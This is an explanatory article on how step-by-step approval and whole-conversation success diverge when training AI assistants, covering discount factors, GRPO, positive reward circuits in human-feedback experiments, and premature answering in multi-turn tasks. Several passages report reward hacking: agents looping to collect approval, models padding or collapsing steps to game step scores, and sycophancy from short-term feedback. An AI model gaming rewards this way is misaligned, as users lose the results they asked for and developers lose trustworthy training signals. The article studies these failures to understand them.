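# Step-by-step approval and whole-conversation failure in training AI systems

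## Feedback on a step and feedback on the whole

Developers train AI assistants partly on scores. A score can apply to a single step, such as one reply or an agent's web search or purchase, or to the whole interaction, based on whether the user ended up with what they asked for. The two kinds of score often agree. When they don't, an assistant can score well on every step and still leave the user with the wrong result, and training on the step scores then reinforces the behaviour that led to that result.

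Suppose a user wants to change a flight and has three requirements: travel on Friday, arrive before 3 p.m., and pay at most $300. In conversation A, the assistant sends six pleasant replies. It sympathises about the change of plan, describes the options warmly and confirms a seat on a Friday flight, without mentioning that the flight lands at 5 p.m. A rater who reads each reply as it arrives gives all six 0.9 out of 1. In conversation B, the assistant asks whether the user could leave from another airport (0.4), reports that most of Friday's fares are over the limit (0.3), and books a flight that meets all three requirements (0.9).

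| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.9, six times | 0.4, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Sum of ratings | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Average rating | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Right flight booked? | No (0) | Yes (1) |

A wins on the sum and on the average. B is the conversation the user wanted.

### The vocabulary

The terms for this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and learns from rewards. A *turn* is one reply by the assistant. A *step* is any unit of behaviour that someone can score on its own, such as a turn, a call to the airline's booking system or a line of reasoning. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of steps from the first request to the end. The rater's 0.4 for the airport question is a *step-level signal*, and the 0 or 1 in the last row of the table is a *trajectory-level signal*.

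The *policy* is the rule that chooses the next step. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) defines it as a function that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is a language model. Given the same opening request, it might ask about airports in one conversation out of five and start searching in the other four, and training changes those probabilities.

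A *reward* is the number that training attaches to a step. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less if the developer discounts them:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, a reward ten turns away counts as much as an immediate one. When it is 0, only the immediate score counts, and the training is called *myopic*.

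Suppose the ratings are the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first turn is about 4.2 in conversation A and 1.4 in conversation B. With γ = 0, the returns are 0.9 and 0.4. A also has the higher return at every value in between, so looking further ahead doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. Now suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct booking, given at the last turn. With γ = 0.9, the airport question in B has a return of 0.81, while A's friendly opening has a return of 0. With γ = 0, the question's return is also 0, because the booking comes two turns later. A developer who wants the assistant to ask the question needs a reward that tracks success and a horizon long enough to reach it, unless the score for the question already includes a forecast of where it leads.

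Most training methods use the *advantage*, which is how much better a step or trajectory is than the policy's average in the same situation. Say the policy books the right flight in half of its attempts at this request, and in 70 percent of attempts when it opens with the airport question. Measured by bookings, the question has an advantage of 0.2. If the policy's opening replies usually earn a rating of 0.8, then the same question, measured by ratings, has an advantage of −0.4. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely, so here one signal teaches the assistant to ask and the other teaches it not to. (In practice nobody knows the 70 percent. Working out how much each step contributed to the final result is the problem of *credit assignment*.)

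### Where the scores come from

The easiest step-level signal to collect is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button that many chat products put under each reply. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an extra reward signal built from those clicks in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which users give to roughly 0.1 percent of messages. They trained a classifier on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a Love reaction, based on the reply and up to ten turns of history.

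Han and colleagues chose the heart because users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and it measures whether users came back, not whether they got help. Giving the classifier a large weight in training raised Love reactions by 28 percent in a live test but lowered helpfulness scores somewhat. They warn that weighting this signal too heavily produces sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

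Paid raters judge more carefully, but they too usually judge a single reply at a time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some raters read a stored conversation and judged only its last reply. Others chatted with a character live and judged its replies after each turn. According to Lambert, developers normally collect preferences only between replies to the final prompt of a conversation, and when raters judge replies at every turn, the conversation traditionally continues with the reply they chose.

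Human feedback also costs more. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more, and a judgement by a language model at less than a cent. The rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. This difference matters for long interactions because random errors in ratings tend to average out over many conversations, but a consistent bias towards cheerful replies does not.

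Developers can't pay people to score every reply in a training run, so they train a *reward model* to predict the scores people would give. These predictions are rough. The latest Meta model in one series of tests agreed with the raters on about 75 percent of pairs of replies from stored conversations and 65 percent of pairs from live ones, while chance agreement would be 50 percent.

Nie and colleagues also report a case in which training relied too heavily on such a model. By the reward model's scores, the twelfth version's replies beat its predecessor's on 70.7 percent of prompts from real users, well above the usual range of 50 to 65 percent. But in a seven-day test on live users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team blames overfitting, meaning that the policy had begun to produce replies that the reward model scored unreliably. Engagement isn't the same as getting what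 one came for, so this is evidence of a gap between reply scores and a longer-run measure, but only indirect evidence of a gap between reply scores and success.

Trajectory-level signals are easiest to get when a program can check the result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) name exact answers, checklists and functional tests as suitable sources in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of training methods for agents that search and read on a user's behalf. In the flight example, a program could open the booking record after the conversation and return 1 if the date is Friday, the arrival time is before 3 p.m. and the price is within the limit, and 0 otherwise. Such a check ignores tone, effort and anything said along the way, and it misses any requirement that nobody wrote into it.

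Before ChatGPT, Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that users should evaluate what an agent has achieved and leave credit assignment to the learning algorithm. Users who rate single actions have to assign the credit themselves, which requires knowing roughly how to do the task well. The rater of conversation B has this problem, because scoring the airport question fairly requires predicting what the answer to it will make possible.

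Leike and colleagues' argument depends on their stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They also acknowledge that credit assignment can be very hard when rewards are sparse. Outcome feedback therefore saves the rater some work but leaves the algorithm with the difficult problem of working out which actions led to the reward.

### Training on single replies

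Preference training is the method that made ChatGPT's early versions pleasant to use, and in its standard form it works on one reply at a time. A developer takes a conversation up to some point, call it x, and has the model write two possible next replies. A rater chooses one. The reward model r then learns to score the chosen reply above the rejected one by minimising

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

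where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores one reply at 2 and the other at 1, its prediction is that raters will choose the first about 73 percent of the time. Next, the language model writes fresh replies to stored conversations, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

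This ignores what happens after the reply. Lambert explains that one prompt and one reply make up a complete episode, and that the reply does not determine the next prompt. Developers usually set γ to 1, but this only treats every word of the reply as part of the same action. At the level of the conversation, this is the γ = 0 case. Nie and colleagues trained Meta's characters this way, keeping the conversation histories fixed and improving only the final reply. This saved them from simulating whole conversations, and they list better multi-turn training among the remaining problems.

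A variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. Some developers extend it to agents by collecting preferences at each stage of a task. Li and colleagues call the resulting credit assignment "inherently myopic", because comparing two snippets at one step cannot show which earlier choice caused a later failure.

This is right about the algorithm, but the training need not go wrong. A rater with good foresight could rate the airport question highly, and then even myopic training would teach the assistant to ask it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what raters can see and when they are asked to rate.

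### Comparing whole attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The established method, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well the policy could expect to do. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. The policy attempts one task several times (64 times per question in the original experiments), a reward model or a program scores each attempt, and the advantage of attempt i is

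Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If conversations A and B form a group of two, the booking check gives them scores of 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. Summing the step ratings gives scores of 5.4 and 1.6, with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.9, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. Averaging the ratings gives the same advantages as summing them. GRPO trains the model to raise whichever score the developer supplies, so comparing whole attempts doesn't prevent this reversal if each attempt's score only combines its step ratings.

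In its basic form, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a refinement, describes this as uniform credit, regardless of what each step contributed to the outcome. With the booking check, B's airport question gets full credit for the success, as it should, but a useless turn in a successful conversation would get the same credit. Over many attempts, such turns should also appear in failures, so their credit should roughly cancel, but this takes many attempts when trajectories are long.

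The attempts can also be too alike. If all of them fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) makes the related point that the quality of the learning signal depends on how varied the attempts are. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version that assigns credit to individual steps. A reward model scores each step of reasoning, and a step's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that step onward.

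In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single Minecraft agent with GRPO, using both kinds of signal. They first rewarded individual steps, giving 1 for an action that matched a reference action and 0 for any other. The agent's steps became accurate, but it favored a few types of action, which they say limited exploration and hindered long tasks. They then rewarded complete attempts for success, with a small penalty for length, and applied the result to every step.

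The finished agent had an average success rate of 54.6 percent across more than 800 tasks, compared with 41.6 percent for a version that skipped the single-step stage. So single-step training was useful preparation, even though He and colleagues did not think training should stop there.

### How the two come apart

Approvals add up, so a policy can gain from extra pleasant turns and, in the extreme, from a positive circuit, a loop of steps that returns to its starting point with a net positive reward. A rater who sees only the next reply compares a question with an answer, and never sees the better answer that the question would have led to. Users can also approve a reply before they see its consequences, as when a user thanks the assistant on Monday and finds out about the landing time on Friday. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) by saying that it had "focused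 too much on short-term feedback". Small or invisible errors also accumulate, so a wrong date in an agent's second tool call can spoil a dozen later calls that each look correct. Conversely, a policy can reach the goal more often although its single steps score no better, or even score worse, as they did in conversation B.

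## Why adding up approvals can reward never finishing

Partway through the flight conversation, suppose the assistant has found a flight that meets all three requirements. If it books the flight, it earns a reward of 2 and the conversation ends. If it offers to go over the options again, the rater finds this considerate and gives it 0.5. The recap leaves the task where it was, so on the next turn the assistant has the same choice. An assistant that recaps forever has a return of

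0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Return from recapping forever | Return from booking now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | about 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 2 |
| 1 | unlimited | 2 |

The two returns are equal at γ = 0.75. Above that, an assistant that maximises its return never books the flight. The developer could raise the reward for booking, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to exceed 50, and at γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. Capping the number of turns doesn't solve the problem either. With a cap of 20 turns and γ = 1, the assistant gets the highest return, 11.5, by recapping 19 times and booking on the last turn.

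Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. It arises when a loop of behaviour yields more reward than punishment, the learner gives weight to later rewards, and reaching the goal ends the rewards. People who write reward functions by hand have known about such loops since the 1990s. One of their remedies, potential-based shaping, rewards only changes in progress towards the goal, so a loop yields no net reward. Knox and Stone showed that ordinary people create the same loops when they give the feedback.

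### People praise more than they punish

Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people trained a simulated agent to complete a task. In the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave positive feedback more often than negative. Over the whole experiment, 69.8 percent of the feedback was positive.

Knox and Stone then reviewed records from their earlier studies of 46 people who had trained agents. Of these trainers, 27 had taught an agent to play Tetris, and 19 had worked on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. All but one of the 46 gave more reward than punishment, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

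Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) found signs of the same bias in a small study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*. They showed 14 people recordings of a robot trying to pick up a plush toy and put it in the right place. Half of the recordings were failures, yet people gave more positive than negative feedback. The average ratio of positive to negative was 1.7 for a robot with a plain face and 2.7 for the same robot with a cute one. The difference between the two faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), so the study is better evidence for the general bias than for an effect of cuteness. If that effect is real, it would matter for chat assistants, since developers try hard to make them likeable.

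### Agents that maximised human approval

In Knox and Stone's experiments, people trained agents by pressing one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A program called TAMER learned to predict this feedback for each action in each situation, and the agents learned from its predictions. TAMER's model of the trainer is an early relative of the reward models that developers now use for language models.

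For mountain car, Knox and Stone trained reinforcement learning agents to maximise the approval predicted by models of the 19 earlier trainers, using 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of at most 400 time steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car still short of the hilltop when time ran out. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents at γ = 1 often did well at first, then quickly got worse with more training.

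Training succeeded in the narrow sense that, for all 19 models, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted approval per attempt than the agent with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents that failed the task, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

The researchers point out a weakness in this experiment. The 19 people had originally trained a fully short-sighted agent, and trainers probably adjust their feedback to the agent they are training. Someone who could see the car going in circles might have stopped rewarding it.

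In the second experiment, Knox and Stone recruited people online to train a simulated robot live to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors (γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1) until it had found the water five times or made 300 moves. There were 42 usable sessions, 7 to 10 for each discount factor. Success fell as γ rose and the robots became more far-sighted. Compared with γ = 0, the drop in full success was very clear at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), less clear at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and not detectable at 0.7.

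The trainers adapted. At γ = 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Within each group, the robots that never found the water had the most generous trainers. The arithmetic above predicts this result, which would be very odd if approval simply tracked good work.

Adapting wasn't enough for most people. After training, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's reward model for loops with a positive total and found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83 percent. (Their preview of the results gives 86.6 percent, which doesn't match this count.) Even half of the people who had mostly punished had created such a loop.

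Making all feedback negative would encourage the agent to finish quickly, but Knox and Stone reject this fix because it assumes that every ending is a success. An assistant that loses points on every turn can stop the losses by immediately booking the wrong flight or saying that it can't help.

### Letting rewards continue past the goal

Knox and Stone then repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the robot found the water, it went back to the start and its rewards kept adding up, so finishing no longer stopped it from earning more approval. They call this a continuing task, as opposed to an episodic one.

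In the flight example, the next customer arrives as soon as the assistant has made a booking. If a typical request takes three turns worth 0.5, 0.5 and 2, an assistant that keeps completing requests averages 1 per turn, twice the average of the recap loop. Adding the same amount to every reward raises both averages equally, so a generous rater no longer changes which behaviour has the higher average. A loop is still a problem if its reward per turn is higher than the average from completing requests.

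The change worked. Each discount factor γ had 20 to 23 usable sessions, and success was similar at every γ below 1, though slightly higher at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from live human reward.

Knox and Stone also took the robots that had mastered the route and blocked it just before the water. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 9 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. When the robots started from each of ten squares off the usual route, 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 reached the water from all ten. This suggests that the robots trained at 0.99 had learned where the goal was as well as which moves to make, though Knox and Stone warn that robots in different groups may have had different amounts of experience with those squares.

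The success depended on a maze so small that the algorithm could recompute the value of every square about 40 times per move. Algorithms for larger problems mostly update the values of situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone tried an algorithm of that kind on the continuing task, the median time to the first success rose from 70 moves to 250. They suspect that generous feedback is again the cause. Squares the robot has visited gain positive values while distant squares stay at zero, so the robot tends to stay where it has already been.

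In a further experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. The continuing version still did better overall than the episodic one, but by a smaller margin. In the episodic version, the weaker algorithm got better results than the stronger one, and Knox and Stone suggest this was because it was worse at finding the loops. They advise using short-sighted learning in current applications and treating far-sighted learning as a subject for research. They also caution that a different interface, task or set of instructions might have changed the results.

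One could train a chat assistant as if requests never stopped arriving, but standard methods don't. GRPO, for example, compares several attempts at one task, so an attempt that finishes early gets no credit for the time it frees up.

### Approval as a label

People may give rewards that a learner could easily exploit because they don't think of them as something the learner will try to accumulate. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two ways a trainer might expect a learner to treat feedback. The learner might try to collect as much positive feedback as possible over time, or it might take each piece of feedback as a judgment of whether its last action was correct. Trainers who expect the second kind of learner have no reason to keep track of the total.

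The experiments used virtual dogs in a garden of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, and flowerbeds filled the other four tiles. Participants had to teach the dogs to reach the house by the path. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 moves, each by a different dog, and rated every move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

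Ho and colleagues then added up the ratings for six moves that form a loop that goes up the path, one tile towards the house, down through the flowerbeds and back to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that wanted treats would have kept repeating the loop and never gone inside.

In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were scripted, so it improved over the first days whatever the trainer did, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The average total for the loop was now +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

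In the first experiment, 92 percent of participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than no feedback at all. They expected the dog to weigh later praise against earlier scolding, but they still rewarded the loop. Ho and colleagues conclude from this that people use approval to label actions as correct and do not expect learners to accumulate it.

That reading fits only part of the data. When Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 people by their ratings, 17 followed the labelling pattern closely. Another 17 rewarded any move along the path, including moves away from the house, and punished any move into the flowerbeds. The researchers call this state training, and neither of their models predicts it. It creates an even easier loop, because the dog can earn praise in both directions by walking back and forth on the path. Most of these 17 people had mentioned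 the house when they described the task, so they had probably understood the goal. They may have been teaching in stages, beginning with "stay on the path".

State training has a close parallel in chat. A rater who approves every reply with nothing obviously wrong in it is rating whether the assistant is on the path rather than whether it is getting closer to the house. Such a rater would produce ratings much like those in conversation A.

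The scripted dogs left open whether people would stop rewarding a learner that was visibly exploiting them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested this with learners that responded in real time. They ran three versions of the experiment, with 180 people in each. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised the sum of feedback. The other two treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour that the trainer wanted, using Bayes' rule:

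P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour).

When such a learner is praised for a step towards the house, it gives more weight to every possible target behaviour that includes that step. Once it is confident, more praise for the same step changes almost nothing, whereas a learner that adds up its rewards gains as much from the hundredth treat as from the first.

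All the learners learned to stay on the path most of the time. People could also reliably teach the evidence-based learners to go into the house, but they had much less success with the reward-maximisers, which turned back to collect more praise. The trainers kept praising the reward-maximisers and didn't cut their rewards more than those of the other learners. In the first version, they gave slightly more reward to the algorithms that planned ahead. People had less success training algorithms that were better at maximising reward. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

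In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task when an automated trainer gave a large reward for entering the house and punished detours, but people didn't teach that way.

In other results from 2019, ratings of single moves averaged −0.03, so people rewarded and punished about equally, yet the ratings around their loops still added up to a positive total. Generous feedback overall makes such loops more likely, but only the feedback on a loop's own steps needs to be generous.

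In the other, more encouraging result, 41 people trained a scripted dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row, and the average total for the loop fell to +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero. Praise for the correct steps fell steadily but remained positive. Given enough time, human trainers may remove some of the loops themselves. A fixed reward model trained on early ratings won't do this, because it keeps predicting the early praise until someone retrains it.

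Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that giving feedback a reward-maximiser can't exploit becomes too much work as tasks grow. Suppose a trainer gives a pigeon food for stepping towards a button. Stepping away from the button now has value too, because it lets the pigeon earn more food by stepping towards the button again. The trainer has to foresee and punish the step away and any other move that would set up another reward, so each reward requires several punishments.

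People seem to think of punishment as a message too. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, if it communicates something. Treating feedback as a message doesn't make it very informative, though. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* points out that such feedback rates the action the learner took without identifying the best one, so the learner still has to experiment.

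### Approval as an advantage

A fixed label isn't quite right either, because people judge the same action differently depending on who performs it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, told participants that their virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden area but wasn't the shortest.

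On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They apparently compared the step with what they expected from that dog. The advantage is a similar comparison, with the policy's average as the baseline.

MacGlashan and colleagues used this observation to build a learning algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Most reinforcement learning algorithms calculate the advantage from rewards by estimating how much reward will follow. COACH instead uses the trainer's feedback directly as the advantage and never adds up predicted future feedback. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely.

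This should also weaken loops over time. The advantage of an action a in situation s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected return after taking the action and V is the expected return from the policy's usual behaviour. If the policy always takes action a, then V equals Q and the advantage is zero. A trainer whose feedback followed this formula would stop praising a recap as soon as recapping became a habit.

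MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones, and it also forgot things. They gave the TAMER robot many rapid rewards for staying still, and when they later gave it a single reward for the same thing, it began to move. The single reward was less than TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered TAMER's estimate of the reward for staying still. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens an action.

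One of the paper's authors trained the robot, so the demonstration shows what COACH can do with a skilled trainer but not how it would do with ordinary users. The 2019 dog experiment also fits the theory imperfectly, because people still praised the correct steps after seven perfect days, when those steps no longer had any advantage. Real feedback seems to lie somewhere between a fixed label and a true advantage.

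### What short-sighted training costs

The simplest remedy is to set the discount factor, γ, to 0. The learner then considers only the reward for its next step, so a loop can't become more valuable by adding up rewards over several steps. Knox and Stone noticed that researchers had already been lowering γ without saying why. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely use a value below 0.9, but most projects that learned from human reward had used values between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER used 0.

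Standard preference training has the same protection, because a policy trained on single replies can't learn to collect approvals across turns. Positive circuits become a risk when developers train on whole conversations but still use the approval of each reply as the reward.

Knox and Stone say that a trainer has to micromanage a short-sighted agent, because the feedback can convey which action to take but not what the actions are for. In the blocked maze, for example, none of the robots trained at γ = 0 found another way to the water. In the flight example, the rater has to know in advance that the airport question leads to a better booking.

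Some proposals accept this and combine short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, so that raters score each step by where they expect it to lead. This can work when a knowledgeable person can recognise a good step on sight. It works poorly on tasks where the right early steps are not obvious, which are the tasks where developers most want to train on whole trajectories.

### From grid worlds to language models

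An endless loop is less likely for a language model in conversation than for a robot in a maze. The transcript grows with every turn, so the model never returns to exactly the same situation. A reward model can mark down the third recap if it reads the whole transcript rather than only the latest reply. Users get annoyed and leave. Training also usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which rarely recaps 19 times. A few unnecessary turns before the booking therefore seem more likely than an assistant that never books.

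The people in these experiments also had a scale with a clear zero, where "do nothing" sat between punishment and reward. Reward models trained on pairs of replies have no such zero, which makes the problem worse. Their training uses only the difference between the two scores, so a reward model that adds 3 to every score fits the comparisons just as well. The extra 3 is harmless in single-reply training. But if the developer adds up the scores over a conversation, the assistant's incentive depends on this constant, which no rater chose. The assistant would get a bonus of 3 for every additional turn, or be pushed to end conversations early if the model subtracted 3 instead.

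There is some direct evidence of padding, mostly from models rewarded for the parts of a single long answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with one reward for similarity to human critiques and another for the outcome. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became extremely long. The similarity reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the program that scored similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

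This is the closest thing to a positive circuit in a language model, because the model earned reward repeatedly for the same unit of text while the result got worse. The match isn't exact because the similarity score was not a simple sum of approvals.

Averaging the step scores doesn't reliably prevent padding. In experiments reported in *ScalePRM* (2025), part of the reward was the average score of the steps in a solution. Models learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps, because each was easy to get right and raised the share of correct steps. When the researchers instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, without a penalty for errors, models put the entire solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1.

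*Stop Summation* (2025) describes another collapse of this kind. The method of computing advantages penalised answers with more steps, and the model eventually wrote a single enormous step. The paper proposes giving credit by the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that adding a good step can't raise the total.

These experiments show that models learn to take more or fewer steps, depending on which the scoring rewards. They don't show an assistant keeping a user in conversation to collect more approval. A direct test would train two copies of an assistant on summed ratings from the same simulated users, with a constant added to every rating for one copy. If that copy learned to hold longer conversations than the other without completing more requests, the extra turns would result from adding up approvals.

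## Why rating the next reply discourages questions

Adding up approvals can reward an assistant for prolonging a conversation. Rating replies one at a time instead risks encouraging it to answer when it should first ask a question.

Suppose the user in the flight example begins by writing only that they need to fly to London on Friday. One reply recommends a particular flight, with its times and price. Another asks when the user has to arrive and how much they want to spend. A rater comparing the two sees a finished answer next to a request for more information. The recommendation relies on guesses about time and budget, but nothing in the conversation so far shows that the guesses are wrong.

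In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that assistants often assume one reading of an ambiguous request because annotators rate replies after seeing only the conversation so far. These annotators can't easily tell how useful a clarifying question will be, so they may favour answers that are "complete but presumptuous". In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) observed the behaviour in GPT-4o, which asked for clarification only 15 percent of the time when given questions labelled as ambiguous.

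Careful raters can produce the same bias. Say 60 percent of the people who send the London request want the cheapest flight and 40 percent want the earliest. The assistant can guess "cheapest" or ask. If every rater judges as the sender of the request, 60 percent prefer the guess because it matches what they wanted, and 40 percent prefer the question. A reward model trained on these choices scores the guess about 0.4 higher than the question, because σ(0.4) is roughly 0.6. Yet the guess fails 40 percent of users, and the question could have led to the right flight for everyone.

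### When a request arrives in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how much worse models do when users reveal what they want bit by bit (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025). They took about 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces they call shards. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

One of the instructions was a maths problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards add the opponent, the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time. A model that calculates before it receives the melting rate will answer three hours, and then has to change its answer to five.

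A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. Nobody told the assistant that the request would be incomplete. A program scored every full answer the assistant gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out. Only the assistant's best score counted, so it had several chances in a sharded conversation and only one when the whole instruction came at once.

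The researchers compared five conditions. The scores below are averages out of 100 for two models on four of the tasks.

| Condition | What the assistant receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the shards in one message, as a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Sharded | One shard at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | A sharded conversation, then one message repeating every shard | 76.6 | 66.5 |
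| Snowball | A new shard each turn, together with all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The main experiment tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the first three conditions. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths word problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Ten runs of each combination of model, instruction and condition produced more than 200,000 conversations.

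Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in shards, with an average relative loss of 39 percent. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models scored 95 percent as well on the concatenated shards as on the original instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues then split the loss into two parts. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average score on ten problems falls from 90 to 60. If it now solves six of them every time and the other four never, it has lost aptitude. If it can still solve nine of them but succeeds only about two times in three, it has lost reliability. The results looked more like the second case. Aptitude fell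 by about 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, and a model's good and bad runs on the same sharded instruction differed by about 50 points on average.

### Answering too early

The researchers trace much of the problem to premature answers. In the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the assistant first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, the models usually attempted an answer on the first turn, so early and late attempts could not be compared.

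This difference is a correlation, and the set-up may exaggerate it. If the researchers measured progress by the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always count as late, because a correct answer ends the conversation.

Other findings suggest that early answers do harm. The assistant's answers grew longer with each attempt, apparently because it kept parts of earlier guesses that it should have dropped after getting new information. Even the correct programs from sharded conversations were 27 percent longer than those written from full instructions. In the recap condition, the last message contained everything in the concatenated one, and the main difference was the conversation before it, yet GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower.

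Repeating the user's earlier messages at every turn, as in the snowball condition, recovered 18 percent of GPT-4o's loss and 31 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. Telling GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification raised its average only from 59.1 to 60.2. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output still left a large gap between good and bad runs.

Real users may give several facts at once, so Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into different numbers of shards, from two to eight, and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Splitting an instruction in two was enough to make the models much less reliable. The published version of the paper, by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), adds that these instructions were more complex than average, which may explain why two shards were enough.

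### Newer models

Laban and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports that the team later ran the six tasks on newer models and found that the loss fell from 39 to 33 percent. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

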